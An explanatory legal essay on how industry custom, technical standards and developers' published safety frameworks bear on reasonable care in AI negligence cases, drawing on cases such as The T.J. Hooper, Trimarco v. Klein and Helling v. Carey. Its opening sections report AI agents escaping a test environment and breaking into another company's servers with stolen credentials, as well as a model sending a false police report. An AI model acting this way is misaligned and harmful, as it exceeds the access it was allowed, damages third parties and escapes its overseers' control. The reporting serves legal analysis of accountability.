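# Industry Custom and Developers' Own Safety Frameworks as the Standard of Reasonable Care for AI

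## What does negligence law require, and what rules do AI developers set themselves?

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which a person or company that carelessly injures someone must pay for the harm. The test is whether they took reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonably careful person or company would take in the same circumstances. Judges and juries have spent generations working out what that means for drivers and doctors, but they have had only a few years and hardly any verdicts to do so for companies that build AI models. Lawyers on both sides therefore look outside the case law to what other developers do, what technical standards recommend, and what the developer promised in its own published safety policy.

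Both sides in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have already made arguments of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the complaint that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November, which says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that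 the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The reply does not show that OpenAI took the precautions its rivals take against the same problem. A plaintiff can also use the fact that rivals share the problem, as four nonprofit groups did a few days earlier in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, listed incidents such as a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and argued that none of the companies has a realistic plan for preventing more harm.

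Neither lawsuit is for negligence. Bonta sued for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits sued only under that law. If Hugging Face itself sued OpenAI for negligence over its losses, it would have to prove four things, each more likely than not: that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award damages.

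### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Duty is seldom in doubt in cases of bodily injury or property damage. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that state courts may adopt, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write that this general duty already binds frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In one of their hypothetical cases, which is close to what happened two years later, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable.

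Hugging Face might have a harder time. If the agents copied data and left the machines intact, its losses would be mostly clean-up costs and staff time, and courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely economic loss. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that data-breach cases have become a notable exception. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, worries about a wider gap. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no negligence claim against anyone under existing doctrine, because nobody had a duty to guard against that sort of loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cover it.

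Custom, standards and safety policies are relevant to breach. The test is objective, so the jury asks what a reasonable developer would have known and done, whatever this developer actually thought. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts textbook, advises looking for a precaution that the defendant could have taken and did not. After the Hugging Face attack, such precautions would include a more tightly sealed test environment and monitoring that raised an alarm within hours. Whether it was unreasonable to omit one of them depends largely on how its cost compares with the risk it would have removed. Judge Learned Hand turned this comparison into a formula, which Open Casebook calls influential but always controversial.

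According to Choi, a hobbyist and a paid expert face the same standard, and neither can use ignorance of a common technique as an excuse. But developers don't have to adopt cutting-edge research that isn't yet established in practice. That qualification could help defendants a good deal, because many of the methods for controlling AI agents are still research.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable. OpenAI could concede that its monitoring was poor and still argue that better monitoring would not have stopped the agents in time. It would gain less from arguing that the agents acted on their own. Choi thinks a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible even if it could not foresee the specific harm. Ramakrishnan notes that under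 a 2025 California statute, defendants may not plead an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

Negligence also requires damage. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence. According to Stanciuc's account of the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Each of those episodes could support a negligence claim only if it harmed someone.

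### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The judge decides whether a duty exists, because that is a question of law. Each state has its own negligence law, so the details vary, as Smith (2023) observes in a study of Iowa's. The jury usually decides breach. Under the Third Restatement, the judge decides it only when reasonable minds cannot differ about whether the conduct lacked reasonable care (Steenson, 2023).

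Many courts have considered whether a harm was foreseeable when deciding if the defendant owed a duty, which lets judges end a case early. The Iowa Supreme Court dropped that approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) and left foreseeability to the factfinder. In a state that follows Iowa, OpenAI could not easily end Hugging Face's suit early by telling the judge that nobody expected the agents to break out. A jury would probably hear evidence of what OpenAI's researchers had expected.

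A single landmark opinion is unlikely to set the rule for reasonable care in AI. A jury decides one set of facts, usually without giving reasons, and another jury may reach the opposite verdict on much the same facts. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before a verdict. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after long use of a chatbot, the trial court refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and by January 2026 the defendants had agreed to settle. Much of the practical importance of custom, standards and safety policies therefore lies in settlement talks, where each side has to guess what evidence a jury would hear and how it would judge that evidence.

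### Four degrees of legal force

What a jury hears about a yardstick, and what it must then do, depends on the legal force that the law gives to it. There are four possibilities, from weakest to strongest:

- Inadmissible. The judge keeps the material from the jury. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, but under California's Evidence Code Hugging Face could not use that to prove that the earlier safeguards were negligent.
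- Evidence. The jury hears the material and gives it whatever weight it thinks right.
- Rebuttable presumption. The jury must reach a particular conclusion, for instance that the developer fell short of reasonable care, unless the other side proves otherwise.
- Binding rule. The yardstick settles the point. The usual example is negligence per se, the doctrine under which breaking a safety statute, such as a traffic law, itself counts as a breach of reasonable care.

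Whether a malfunction is only evidence of a breach or creates a presumption of one can decide a case. Ramakrishnan proposes a rule for models that plainly malfunction, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. In the milder version, proof of the malfunction would allow the jury to find a breach but not require it to. In the stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had taken care. The stronger version would help Hugging Face a lot, because only OpenAI knows in full how it ran its tests, and a jury that could not decide whether OpenAI had taken care would have to find a breach.

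The weight of a standard as evidence also depends on which side relies on it. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence. Compliance helps a defendant less, because courts typically regard following regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. Choi expects the same of any useful AI standards that emerge. A developer's failure to meet them could help to prove a breach, while meeting them would be persuasive but not automatic proof of care. Legislatures can change this balance by enacting a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions.

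### Custom, technical standards and safety frameworks

Custom is what most members of a trade do about a given risk, whether or not anyone has written it down. Juries may hear evidence of it, but since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, American courts have generally refused to treat it as conclusive. Their reason, which Choi also applies to AI, is that an entire industry can lag behind acceptable levels of precaution.

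A technical standard is a written specification or recommended process from a standards body or public agency, and it is usually voluntary. A prominent American example for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Choi describes why it is difficult to show that a developer fell short of this framework. It consists largely of broad principles such as safety, resilience and fairness, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". Its drafters acknowledge that experts do not agree on how to measure these qualities. A jury would have trouble using the framework to identify the specific precaution that OpenAI should have taken.

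A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to having stated safeguards in place. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that reaches "High" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" capability must also have safeguards during development.

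A clause like that is attractive to plaintiffs because it is more definite than NIST's principles and the defendant wrote it. But Hugging Face's lawyers would still have to argue how much "sufficiently" requires and which half of the clause applied, since the agents that attacked the company were running on models under test, not on a public release.

Such arguments have already begun outside the courts. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, February 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping to its own safety commitments, which the California statute SB 53 now makes binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the model as the company's first in the "High" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI denies that it broke the law.

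### Why so much falls to negligence law

In many dangerous industries a court can start from detailed safety regulations, but few such regulations cover frontier models outside the European Union. Ramakrishnan calls American oversight "anemic" and concludes that tort law will govern most of the risks by default until something better replaces it. The federal government presented all its measures as voluntary until October 2026, when the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents of "rogue" AI and help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes this as the closest the Trump administration had come to mandating anything from them. The order applies only after an incident has happened. California and New York require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and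 report incidents, but a duty to have a framework doesn't specify precautions in the way detailed safety regulations do.

Other kinds of tort liability could partly replace negligence. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been, so custom, standards and safety frameworks would matter much less. Kahn reports growing support for strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are generally reluctant to add to the short list of activities that attract it as abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Products liability is uncertain too, because state courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan also argues that it would not cover harm from models that a company uses only internally. If so, it would not cover an attack such as the one on Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan considers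 ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

Plaintiffs are already suing despite the uncertainty. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and PPC Land (2026) lists common-law negligence among the claims. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites another OpenAI document, the published "Model Specifications", as the source of policies and requirements that the company set for itself. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five private complaints alongside them.

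## Does following common practice prove reasonable care?

Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't prove that it took reasonable care. A jury may find a company negligent even if it did exactly what its competitors did. Medicine is the main exception. Lawyers usually trace the general rule to *The T.J. Hooper*, a dispute over two sunken coal barges. The trial judge and the appeal court disagreed about what was customary in the towing trade, but both held the same company liable.

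### Two tugs without working radios

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), recounts in *The T.J. Hooper* that the weather stayed good through the next day and that the only worrying sign that evening was a ring around the moon. Around midnight both tows passed the Delaware breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon on 9 March they were in a gale near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank the following day after the tug had taken off the crew.

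Four other tugs had left the Virginia Capes on the same afternoon with three loaded barges each, and all four put in at the breakwater on 8 March. The three of their masters who testified had all picked up forecasts of strengthening easterly winds on their radio receivers, and Coxe was satisfied that none of them would have stopped without those forecasts. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received no forecasts. The *Hooper*'s receiver belonged to her master and was practically useless before she left port, and the *Montrose* had a home-made set that worked badly. Both masters admitted that they would have put in at the breakwater if they had heard the forecasts, though the *Hooper*'s master later qualified his answer.

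The coal's owners claimed against both the barge owner and the tug owner, and the barge owner claimed against the tug owner. The barges were in poor condition. One was overloaded, and before the voyage the other had been taking on a foot or more of water a day. Coxe therefore let the barge owner recover only half its loss from the tugs. He found nothing wrong with how the masters had read the sky and the barometer. He wrote that the negligence claim against the tugs would fail unless they had a duty to carry working radios, and no statute required radios on tugs of that type.

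Coxe derived the duty to supply radios from custom. He reasoned that the standard of seaworthiness rises with new equipment, particularly once common usage has made a device part of the regular outfit. The most damaging evidence came from one of the tug owner's own witnesses, a Captain Powell, who estimated that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios. Although many of the sets belonged to the masters personally, Coxe thought that radio use was close to "a universal practice", which the two tugs had not matched. He held that tug owners had to supply working sets.

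The tug owner appealed and lost again, for a different reason. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand wrote that it was "not fair to say" that coastwise carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs with radios. Coxe had counted tugs with a radio on board, but Hand counted owners who supplied one and found only one company. The other owners left the matter to their crews or may not have considered it at all.

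Hand did not treat this finding as a complete defence for the tug owner. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, and that courts, including his own, had sometimes treated a trade's general practice as the legal standard. But he said a trade could never set its own test, because the whole trade might have been slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions, he wrote, are so imperative "that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

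Hand then explained why radios were a precaution of this kind. A suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable if someone maintained it. Twice a day it could receive a forecast based on the widest possible information. A tug towing heavy barges strung out over half a mile had little power to manoeuvre, so it was in danger in weather that sturdier vessels could ignore, and it had no other way to learn of such dangers in time. Fifteen years later he turned this comparison of cost with risk into a formula. On causation, he reasoned that prudent masters who had heard the forecast would have gone in. The ten o'clock forecast on the evening of 8 March warned of winds "becoming fresh to strong", and the tows did not pass the breakwater until about midnight.

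Hand's sentence about universal disregard went further than the case needed. By his own account the trade had no custom, since some tugs had radios and some didn't. In that situation, he wrote, a court can say that those who thought the device necessary were right "and the others too slack". This narrower point may be more useful to people suing AI developers, who will often be able to name one company that took a precaution and several that did not. But Hand also found that radios were cheap, dependable and plainly useful, so he wasn't relying only on the fact that one company supplied them. A plaintiff who points to one developer's system for monitoring its agents would still have to prove something similar about the system's cost and effectiveness.

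*The T.J. Hooper* was an admiralty case without a jury, and Hand based liability on the tugs' unseaworthiness, but later courts have applied his reasoning to negligence generally. The Ninth Circuit cited it in *Charter Communications v. County of Santa Cruz* (2002) for the proposition that custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. The First Circuit cautioned in *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996) that a court should not conclude, without good reason, that a whole trade has lagged.

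### The rule that custom settles the matter, and its rivals

Forty years earlier in Pennsylvania, following the practice of the trade was a complete defence. *Titus v. Bradford* (1890) concerned the death of a brakeman on a narrow-gauge railroad that regularly carried standard-gauge car bodies on its narrower trucks. When the parts did not fit, workers packed hardwood blocks between them and tied the blocks down with telegraph wire. Justice Mitchell reversed a judgment against the railroad, calling the ordinary usage of the business "the unbending test of negligence in methods, machinery, and appliances". Proof that the practice was dangerous, or that the employer knew of a safer one, would not have mattered. A jury could judge how an individual had behaved, but Mitchell would not let it "dictate the customs or control the business of the community".

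The railroad might well have won even under a milder rule. The evidence against it was thin. The plaintiff's own witnesses called the practice normal and none called it dangerous; the most critical said only that he "had his doubts". Mitchell also held that the brakeman had accepted the risk, because he had worked on such trains for five or six months and before that on the hoist that moved the car bodies.

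Pennsylvania's courts used the test mainly to protect defendants. A decade later, *Cunningham v. Fort Pitt Bridge Works* described it as a test for disproving negligence. An employer was therefore not negligent if it followed custom, and not necessarily negligent if it didn't. Modern courts, by contrast, tend to give more weight to a departure from custom than to compliance with it.

Maine had already taken the opposite position in *Mayhew v. Sullivan Mining Co* (1884). A mining company cut a ladder-hole, three feet by twenty-six inches, in a platform that a contractor named Mayhew used every day, and put up no rail, light or warning. Mayhew fell thirty-five feet. At trial, the judge did not let the company ask a miner with twenty-five years' experience whether he had ever seen a railing around such a hole, and Justice Barrows upheld that ruling. He wrote that even if every mine since the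 days of Tubal-Cain, the biblical metalworker, had left its ladder-holes unguarded, that would have no tendency to show ordinary prudence. Ordinary care is the care prudent people would take, and a company that takes less is not excused because everyone else does the same.

Barrows also had practical reasons. A jury could judge an unmarked hole in a floor as well as any expert could, and evidence about other mines would have distracted it with arguments about whether their ladder-holes were comparable. The risk of distraction remains when comparing AI companies, whose models and tests differ in many ways. But the point about the jury's own judgment does not carry over, because few jurors can tell without help whether a test environment for AI agents was secure enough. Evidence about how other developers build theirs would be some of the most useful help available.

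American courts eventually adopted a position between these two, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes stated in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*. A conductor had ordered a brakeman onto the roofs of freight cars that everyone knew were covered in ice. The engine stopped suddenly, and the brakeman lost his balance, caught his trousers on a projecting nail, and fell between the cars. The railroad argued that its liability should depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. Holmes (1903) rejected this argument, writing for the US Supreme Court that usual practice may be evidence, but "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence".

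In applying that sentence to the facts, he accepted that freight trains normally bump and jerk, and that under ordinary circumstances nobody can complain. But the railroad knew about the ice and knew that men were on the roofs, so a jury could find that it had a duty to stop gently. A custom that is reasonable for the conditions in which it developed may be unreasonable for a defendant who knows that its own conditions are worse. If OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face that it had repeatedly lost control of its agents in testing, evidence that its test environment was of the usual kind would carry less weight, because the jury would want to know whether such an environment was good enough for agents with that record.

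### What the rule is today

Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which follows Holmes, treats a defendant's compliance with custom as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find negligence (H2O course book, *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*). The section also treats a departure from custom that increases risk as evidence of negligence, but does not require the jury to find negligence.

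Either side can therefore use custom as evidence, but it binds neither. In *Titus*, Mitchell held that the trial judge should have directed a verdict for the railroad, which would have ended the case before the jury deliberated. Under section 13, by contrast, a developer that proves it fully complied with industry custom may still have to wait for a jury's decision or settle to avoid one.

Compliance does have persuasive value. According to the Restatement's commentary, it confirms that the defendant "has behaved in an ordinary way". That makes it harder to portray the company as unusually reckless, and a jury may hesitate to condemn a practice if that means condemning a whole industry. Custom is also evidence of whether a precaution is practical. If no competitor has managed to use it, the plaintiff will need to explain convincingly how the defendant could have.

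*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) looks at how courts treat this sort of evidence in reported technology cases. It defines standards broadly enough to include industry custom as well as written specifications and company policies. Courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, and they rarely found noncompliance sufficient by itself. The sample is relatively small and leaves out unreported cases, so it can't show how custom affects the many disputes that settle. The results do suggest that courts have not returned to the Pennsylvania rule when the technology is complicated. Hurwitz and Lu were also surprised by how often the parties fought over whether the jury should hear about a standard at all.

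### What a departure from custom proves

Custom is often more useful to plaintiffs than to defendants. The leading example is *Trimarco v. Klein*. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the shower door in his New York apartment to get out of the bath when it shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass, but it looked like tempered safety glass, and he and his wife had assumed it was. A jury assessed his damages at $400,000 and reduced them by 40 per cent for his own carelessness. An intermediate court then dismissed the case, holding that the landlord had no duty to replace the glass unless someone had warned him about it or a similar accident had happened in the building.

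New York's highest court disagreed. Its opinion in *Trimarco v. Klein* (Fuchsberg, 1982) gives several reasons why custom is strong evidence. Custom reflects the experience and judgement of many people. It shows that a precaution is feasible, because others are using it in ordinary conditions. It gives everyone in the trade a chance to learn the safer method, so a defendant may be at fault for not knowing it. It also helps a jury work out what society generally expects of people in that line of business.

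Trimarco's expert testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since at least the early 1950s. Safety organisations and federal agencies had published warnings about plain glass. The landlord's own managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords installing new shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. Given this evidence, the landlord could hardly argue that the safer material was impractical or unknown in the business.

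If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, its lawyers could try the same approach. If several other developers ran similar tests on agents with no route to the public internet, their practice would undermine any claim that such isolation makes testing impossible. It would also suggest that OpenAI knew of the precaution or should have. It would be weaker evidence of what society expected, since outsiders seldom see how AI companies test their models. The lawyers would still have to show that developers share a practice this definite. Fuchsberg required a custom to be "fairly well defined" and in the same line of business, but not universal.

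He also wrote that customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else", so the jury must be satisfied that a custom is reasonable before it holds anyone to it. He approved the trial judge's instruction that one landlord's use of a safer practice does not establish a standard. That instruction seems to conflict with Hand's remark about the tug owners who were "too slack", but the two are compatible if one company's practice is relevant as evidence of cost and feasibility, and the jury still has to decide whether the precaution was worth taking.

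The custom in *Trimarco* applied to new glass, but the door was old. Fuchsberg left the jury to decide whether the modest cost of safety glass, its ready availability and the growing custom of using it had made a once acceptable door unsafe. A developer that keeps an old model in service could face the same argument once competitors add a new safeguard to theirs, even if its practice was ordinary when the model was released.

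Trimarco's verdict did not stand, however. The trial judge had let the jury hear about a statute that required safety glass in new installations from July 1973. The statute did not protect Trimarco because the door was older, and the court ordered a new trial on liability because the statute might have swayed the jury. The court found the evidence of custom sufficient and properly admitted, and New York courts still rely on that ruling. In 2004, in *Munzer v Town of Hempstead*, an appeal court ordered a new trial partly because the judge had limited the testimony of the plaintiff's expert on recreational safety.

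### Should courts defer to custom?

Some scholars think Hand's approach gives custom too little weight, because businesses and their customers can bargain over precautions. Suppose a working radio adds $5 to the cost of each tow and saves the barge owner $20 in expected losses. The barge owner would gladly pay $10 more for a tug with a radio, so the tug company would profit from installing one, and radios would spread without a court requiring them. If the radio saved only $2, no barge owner would pay $5 for it, and a jury that insisted on radios would make the trade spend $5 to save $2. On this view, an established custom already reflects the comparison of cost and risk that a jury is supposed to make, and the people who made it had their own money at stake. A jury sees one accident, after the fact, and may overestimate how obvious the danger was.

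William Landes and Richard Posner, who developed the economic analysis of tort law in the 1980s, argued that courts have good reason to respect custom when injurer and victim already deal with each other, because it is then likely to be efficient. Custom may not be efficient when they are strangers and bargaining is too costly. Richard Epstein, the best-known defender of custom among tort scholars, traced the history of the doctrine in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992). His *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* replies to Jennifer Rothman's warning against relying on custom in intellectual property cases. He accepted some of her points and distinguished useful customs from dubious ones, but still defended custom in a wide range of tort and contract settings.

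*The T.J. Hooper* gives this school some support. The barge owner had a towing contract with the tug owner and could have asked for a radio. If Coxe was right that nearly all coastwise tugs carried one, the trade had already recognized radio's value, and a court could have held the tug owner liable for falling below custom without suggesting that a whole industry might be negligent. If Hand was right that only one company supplied them, it is harder to explain why bargaining had not made radios customary. Radio was still fairly new on tugs, and a barge owner could not easily check whether a master's home-made set worked. While a market adjusts to a new device, custom may reflect what people knew several years earlier.

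The argument fails more clearly when the victim is a stranger. Suppose the $5 radio saves the barge owner $2 and people outside the contract $20. The radio is well worth buying because it saves $22 in total, but nobody who buys or sells towing has a reason to pay for it. The trade will customarily go without it, and that custom will show only that the radio wasn't worth its cost to the trade and its customers.

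For AI, the bargaining argument is strongest when the customer is a large business. A bank buying an AI agent can test it, compare it with rival products and negotiate who pays for costly mistakes. If the bank chose a cheaper product with the usual safeguards, a court might reasonably hesitate to require better ones afterwards. But the bank's losses would usually be financial and governed by its contract, so the disputes where the case for deferring to custom is strongest are the least likely to be decided under negligence law.

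Ordinary users are in a weaker position. They can switch chatbots over price or quality, which gives developers a reason to fix faults that users notice, but they cannot see how a developer tested its model or estimate the chance of a rare but serious injury, so they cannot sensibly pay to reduce that risk. H2O's course book raises this problem in a question about how custom should matter when the parties have unequal information. Mitchell could say that the brakeman in *Titus* had handled the car bodies himself and knew how the railroad carried them, but it would be hard to say that a teenager has similar knowledge of a companion chatbot.

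Bystanders cannot bargain with developers over precautions. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents, and the victim of a stranger who misuses a model has no say in its safeguards. Customers' preferences may even increase the risk to bystanders. Someone who pays for an agent to finish a job may prefer one that stops less often to ask permission, while some of the harm from a missing check falls on whoever owns the computers that the agent damages. Competition could then produce a common practice that suits customers well but would be weak evidence to a court of reasonable care towards anyone else.

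Developers have some reasons to protect bystanders, such as their reputation, the threat of regulation and the prospect of being sued. But a rule that made custom conclusive would remove much of the threat of lawsuits, because no developer would have to pay for harm to bystanders as long as its competitors were equally lax. Bystanders would therefore lose the most from such a rule. Custom is still useful in their cases as evidence of what is technically practical, particularly when a plaintiff proposes a safeguard that nobody has made work.

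A court that deferred to custom for users but ignored it for bystanders could reach contradictory results, because the same safeguard often protects both groups. Suppose an agent with too little monitoring deletes its user's files and then damages another company's servers. The developer's decision about monitoring caused both losses, but the court might have to find that decision reasonable in the user's lawsuit and negligent in the other company's. Section 13 avoids this by applying one rule to everyone and letting the jury decide how much weight to give the custom in each case.

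## When does the law let a profession set its own standard?

Courts traditionally apply a different rule in medical malpractice cases, where reasonable care means what doctors in the same field customarily do. A doctor who followed customary practice wins, even if the jury thinks the whole profession should have done better. Choi notes that courts treat lawyers the same way. If they also treated AI engineers this way, a developer could defeat many claims by showing that its staff worked the way AI engineers usually work.

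### Why courts defer to doctors

*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) reports that American courts held doctors to the ordinary rule at the start of the twentieth century and relaxed it as doctors' social standing rose. Judges came to think that jurors lacked the training to condemn a treatment that most doctors used. They also trusted doctors to put patients' welfare above their own income when settling on a practice, an assumption that would be hard to make about a railroad. Training and licensing support both ideas, since a medical licence is some proof that a doctor knows things a juror doesn't, and a doctor who exploits patients can lose it.

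Even when courts deferred most to medical custom, a jury could find a doctor negligent if medical experts testified that the customary method was itself faulty, or if the carelessness was plain to any layman (Peizer, 1975, *Physicians and Surgeons*). A surgeon who left a sponge inside a patient could not rely on proof that surgeons customarily let nurses count the sponges.

Peters thinks courts now have little reason to defer to medical custom. Custom can lag far behind the evidence. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Cancer doctors were once so sure of the radical mastectomy that they blocked clinical trials of it for decades, and thousands of women had a worthless operation. Doctors also care about money, and cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend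 them far more often than cardiologists who don't.

Many states use conflicting language, so it is hard to say how many still defer to custom. Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected the custom rule by 2000 and nine more that had endorsed a "reasonable physician" test, and he puts the total today at nearly half the states. In many of the others, trial judges let experts testify about what is acceptable, not just what is usual. But Satz and Vertinsky (2025), who coded cases and statutes by hand for *Customary Corruption*, found that custom still plays a critical part in most states and often decides the case. They worry that courts accept prescribing habits shaped by drug companies as the standard of care, and they want courts to abandon the custom rule for prescribing.

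The American Law Institute has now sided with the critics. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the Institute's 2024 Restatement on medical malpractice lets custom inform the standard of care but not determine it. It defines reasonable care as what similar doctors regard as competent, which may be more than they usually do. But states don't have to follow a Restatement, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) warns doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

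### A glaucoma test for patients under 40

Washington's courts broke with the custom rule half a century earlier. Barbara Helling first consulted her ophthalmologists in 1959, for short-sightedness, and from 1963 she came back repeatedly with problems that they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them, Dr Thomas Carey, measured her eye pressure and found that she had glaucoma, a disease in which pressure inside the eye damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had already lost almost all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or longer.

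In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma unless their symptoms suggested it. Carey testified that the disease affected two to three per cent of people over 40 but at most about one in 25,000 younger people. The jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court held that they were negligent as a matter of law and left only the amount of damages for a new trial. Justice Hunter's opinion quoted Holmes and Hand. He wrote that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40.

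Hunter weighed the price of one test against the loss of Helling's sight, but the relevant cost was that of testing everyone in her position, because her doctors could not know in advance which patient had glaucoma. If a test cost $5 and one patient in 25,000 had the disease, ophthalmologists would spend about $125,000 to find each case. That might well be worth paying to prevent blindness, and Helling's repeated complaints may have put her at higher risk than the average young patient, but the court did not do this calculation. The same mistake would be easy to make about an AI safeguard that costs a fraction of a cent per conversation, because the developer has to pay for it in every conversation, not only in the one where it would have prevented harm.

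Justice Utter and two colleagues agreed with the result but were uneasy about blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed. Utter thought the court was in effect imposing something close to strict liability, and he would have done so openly. He believed an innocent patient should not bear a loss that a simple test could have prevented, even if the doctor had acted reasonably by the standards of the specialty.

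Alarmed doctors went to the state legislature. A 1975 bill, which a House committee described as a response to *Helling*, would have measured them by the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession. The version that passed said "possessed" instead. Peizer thought this wording largely restored the old rule, but the Washington Supreme Court disagreed in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979). Elisabeth Gates had a borderline eye pressure reading, and over two years and twelve more visits her eye clinic neither dilated her pupils nor tested her field of vision. She became functionally blind. The majority reasoned that ophthalmologists possessed the skill to use those tests whether or not they usually did so. Justice Dolliver dissented, arguing that changing one word had not changed the legislature's purpose.

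A second statute settled the matter, though not as most commentators had expected. It required the care of a "reasonably prudent" practitioner, whereas a committee's earlier draft had said "average". Utter, now writing for the majority in the Washington Supreme Court's *Harris v. Groth* (1983), concluded that the legislature had deliberately put doctors under the same standard as everyone else. What doctors do is therefore "only some evidence" of reasonable care in Washington. But he also held that patients need expert testimony except in unusual cases such as *Helling*, so a jury can't simply substitute its own idea of good medicine.

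### The English test of responsible opinion

English courts still defer to professional opinion, but a judge can reject it. In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hip sockets. Doctors disagreed about using relaxants, which carried their own risks. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would have done something else. The jury found for the hospital.

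A doctor who relies on *Bolam* needs the support of only a respectable minority of the profession. Choi describes the American custom rule similarly, saying that where a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner may follow any of them, however strongly the others disapprove.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in hospital with breathing difficulties, and a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. His heart stopped and he suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come but argued that she would not have put a breathing tube into him anyway, and an eminent expert testified that not doing so would have been proper. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge must be satisfied that such an opinion has a logical basis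 and that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits. He expected judges to reject expert medical opinion only rarely, and he did not reject it in Patrick's case, so the family lost.

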